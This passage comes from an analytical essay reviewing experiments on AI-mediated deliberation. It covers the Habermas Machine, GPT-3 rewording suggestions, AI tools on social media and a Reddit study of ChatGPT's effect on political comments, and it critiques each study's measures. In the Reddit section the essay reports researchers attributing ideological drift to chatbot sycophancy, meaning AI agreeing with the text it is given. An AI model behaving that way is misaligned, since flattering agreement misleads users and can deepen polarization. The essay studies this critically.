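In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the AI's, with a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The human mediators weren't professionals, and they didn't get a round of criticism and revision.

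The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person switching sides in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so exposure to other views was not enough without mediation.

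This index does not measure how strongly people agree or disagree. One person moving from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" can raise a group's score from 20 to 60, but if everyone in a group moves from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree", the score stays at 100.

The researchers estimated from the text how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions got a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so dissenters' criticism influenced the revisions. But people's own positions tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. A statement can therefore give minority opinions more than proportional weight even when group members are moving towards the majority.

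The team repeated the procedure in an assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Agreement rose again, and opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between slanted statements and these shifts (p = 0.15), though the estimate was in the direction you'd expect if the AI had nudged people. Every group used the Habermas Machine, so the assembly had no comparison group.

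### Why agreement isn't enough

A group's members can come to agree more while their collective answer becomes less accurate. When the four people in the housing example asked the same AI, the variance of their estimates fell from 875 to 5, but the group's answer got worse. A study that used consensus as its outcome measure would count this as an improvement.

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Their assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear. Researchers could easily improve this design by adding a few factual questions with known answers, such as the current size of the prison population, and testing whether groups that agree more also answer more accurately.

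Other critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas didn't want discussion to be organised around consensus. On this view, a system built to maximise approval may work against people's freedom to reason together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they disagree. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a high endorsement score doesn't show that people agree about the policy.

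Which statement counts as most agreeable to a group also depends on the rule the designers choose. Suppose four members of a group rate statement A at 90 out of 100 and the fifth rates it at 10, while all five rate statement B at 65. A has the higher average (74), but B has the higher minimum. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that an earlier version of the system tried both kinds of rule. They present this choice as an advantage because designers could deliberately give minorities more weight. Studies should at least report the lowest endorsement in each group as well as the average.

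Endorsement scores also don't measure what people gain from meeting each other. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants in the Habermas Machine never interact directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, on BLOG@CACM, raises a similar concern and argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Direct contact probably matters little to a council that needs a summary of residents' views, but for a town trying to repair relations between two groups, it could matter more than the statement the AI produces.

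Tessler and colleagues' system treated minorities well, but this may not carry over to other systems either. They trained it on participants' own ratings and rankings, a protection that is missing when a council pastes 1,000 comments into an ordinary chatbot. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) support using AI in deliberation but warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views.

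### Conversations that feel better

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, aimed to improve conversations without seeking agreement. In October 2022, 1,574 Americans entered an online chat about gun laws, each paired with someone who disagreed. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early language model, suggested three rewordings of one person's messages. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and accepted one about two thirds of the time.

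People whose partners had the AI's help rated the conversation about 4 points higher in quality. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect the views of opponents in general, and this gain was about 6 points in conversations that ran to full length. The people who had the AI's help didn't rate the conversation as significantly better. Views on gun policy changed no more than in ordinary chats, as the researchers had predicted and wanted. The benefits were gone nearly three months later.

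Argyle and colleagues defined quality as feeling understood and respected. They note that researchers who study deliberation often measure how often people interrupt, how rigorous their arguments are, or whether they reach a solution instead. Two people who politely assure each other that a false crime statistic is true would score well on feeling understood and respected but badly on rigor. Democratic reciprocity also differs from the antidemocratic attitudes in the megastudy, because someone can respect opponents' opinions and still want their own party to ignore a court ruling.

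In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into groups of five and gave most groups one of four AI tools, such as a chat assistant or suggested replies. All four tools made comments longer, and the one that suggested opening lines also spread participation more evenly. But readers found comments less informative and of lower quality when people had the chat assistant or the opening lines, and all four tools increased dislikes. A platform that chose tools by counting words or active participants would have adopted some that made the discussion worse for readers.

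More participation can also leave people feeling worse. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior member in the minority. One AI system posted its own counterarguments, which made the junior members more satisfied. Another rewrote the junior member's private messages and posted them anonymously. Junior members then contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors dismissed messages that seemed to come from a machine. With only 24 junior members, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the conflict between participation and how people feel is plausible.

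These experiments measured people who had already agreed to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports that telling a representative sample about AI-supported deliberation made people less willing to join and led them to expect lower quality. The effect was weaker among people with positive attitudes to AI. In Vuk and colleagues' discussions, by contrast, labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference to how many arguments people raised. AI may deter people from joining a discussion but affect them much less once they take part. If so, an AI-run assembly could score well on every measure of discussion and still attract an unrepresentative group, so researchers should record who declines.

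### Political comments on Reddit after ChatGPT's release

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied spontaneous discussion in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, using 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, but both became less toxic and less hostile.

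Nobody asked these authors anything. The researchers inferred every outcome from the text.

| What they wanted to know | How they inferred it |
|---|---|
| Political slant, from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) | Whether a comment used phrases that Democrats or Republicans favoured in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants" |
| Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | A model's prediction of the share of human raters who would call the comment toxic |
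| Hostility | How close the comment's words are in meaning to the word "hate" |
| Use of AI | Comment length, passive verbs, how predictable the text was to an older language model, and an AI-text detector |

The slant score counts phrases regardless of what the writer says about them. Someone who writes "the panic about illegal immigrants is absurd" uses a Republican phrase to make a liberal point. Longer comments are also more likely to include a scored phrase, so length alone could move a comment's score away from zero.

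The detector is the weakest part of the study. It rated the average comment only 28.6 per cent likely to be human, although nine of the twelve months of data came from before ChatGPT existed. The researchers therefore used relative scores and labelled the 30 per cent of comments rated least likely to be human as AI-assisted, which fixes the AI-assisted share in advance, whatever the true figure.

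The researchers' explanation of their main results depends on this label, although the results don't. They found that replies labelled as AI-assisted moved towards the politics of the post they were answering, and attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the text they are given. Since most political talk online is between allies, such agreement would make each side more extreme. This is plausible, but a reply that merely repeated the post's vocabulary would also be scored as moving towards its politics. The researchers also found that comments labelled human became more civil, and suggest that polite AI text changed the forum's norms. Undetected AI comments among those labelled human could produce the same pattern.

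### Hostile comments and hostile feelings

Wang and colleagues describe the fall in toxicity and hostility as a fall in affective polarization, but this is a different construct from the thermometer gap in the survey experiments. A comment's toxicity score doesn't depend on its target, so an insult aimed at the commenter's own party counts as much as one aimed at the other. People can also write politely about opponents they despise, particularly if a chatbot drafts the reply. And each comment counts once, so someone who posts 500 times has 500 times the influence of someone who posts once, whereas a survey counts each person equally.

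The study's results suggest a change in manners rather than in feelings about the other side. Among conservative authors, hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to fellow conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. If affective polarization had fallen, the gap between how people treat allies and opponents should have narrowed, but it hardly changed. Anger scores didn't change noticeably either. The researchers stress that they measured content and can't say whether users became less hostile.

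The changes were also small. Average toxicity fell by about 0.002 from 0.173, or roughly 1 per cent. Wang and colleagues say this would move a typical comment from the middle of the ranking to the least toxic fifth, but that may be only because many comments have very similar scores.

### What a before-and-after comparison can't rule out

ChatGPT became available to everyone on the same day, so there was no group without it. Comparing with the previous year removes ordinary seasonal changes. If slant usually shifts by 0.001 each December and shifted by 0.004 in December 2022, the estimated effect of ChatGPT is 0.003. That estimate would also include any effects of other things that were different that winter.

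Wang and colleagues checked for earlier trends by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year, six months or three weeks earlier, and found no similar polarization. These tests help rule out trends that had already begun, including any effect of the midterm elections on 8 November, but they can't rule out the effects of events after the release. A congressional committee recommended criminal charges against Donald Trump on 19 December, and Republicans fought over the choice of Speaker of the House in January. Either event could have changed which phrases people used.

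The way the researchers classified authors may be a bigger problem. They labelled people liberal or conservative from comments posted between June and the start of December 2021, and half of that period is also the "before" period for the comparison year. Suppose an author's comments usually average −0.002 but happen to average −0.005 in autumn 2021. The researchers classify her as liberal partly because of that unusual autumn. By winter she is back to −0.002, so she seems to have become 0.003 less liberal. A year later she averages −0.002 in both autumn and winter. Subtracting the first year's change from the second year's gives −0.003, so she appears to have become more liberal after ChatGPT's release, though she never changed.

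These numbers are invented, but the real estimates were also about 0.003 in each direction. This kind of error would be largest for people who comment rarely, since a few comments are a poor guide to someone's usual views, and the researchers found the most polarization among less active commenters. Those commenters also showed the most signs of using AI, so this pattern doesn't prove that the result is an artefact. The finding on civility avoids this problem because the researchers didn't classify anyone by how toxic they were. They could repeat the analysis of slant with commenters classified only by what they posted before September 2021.
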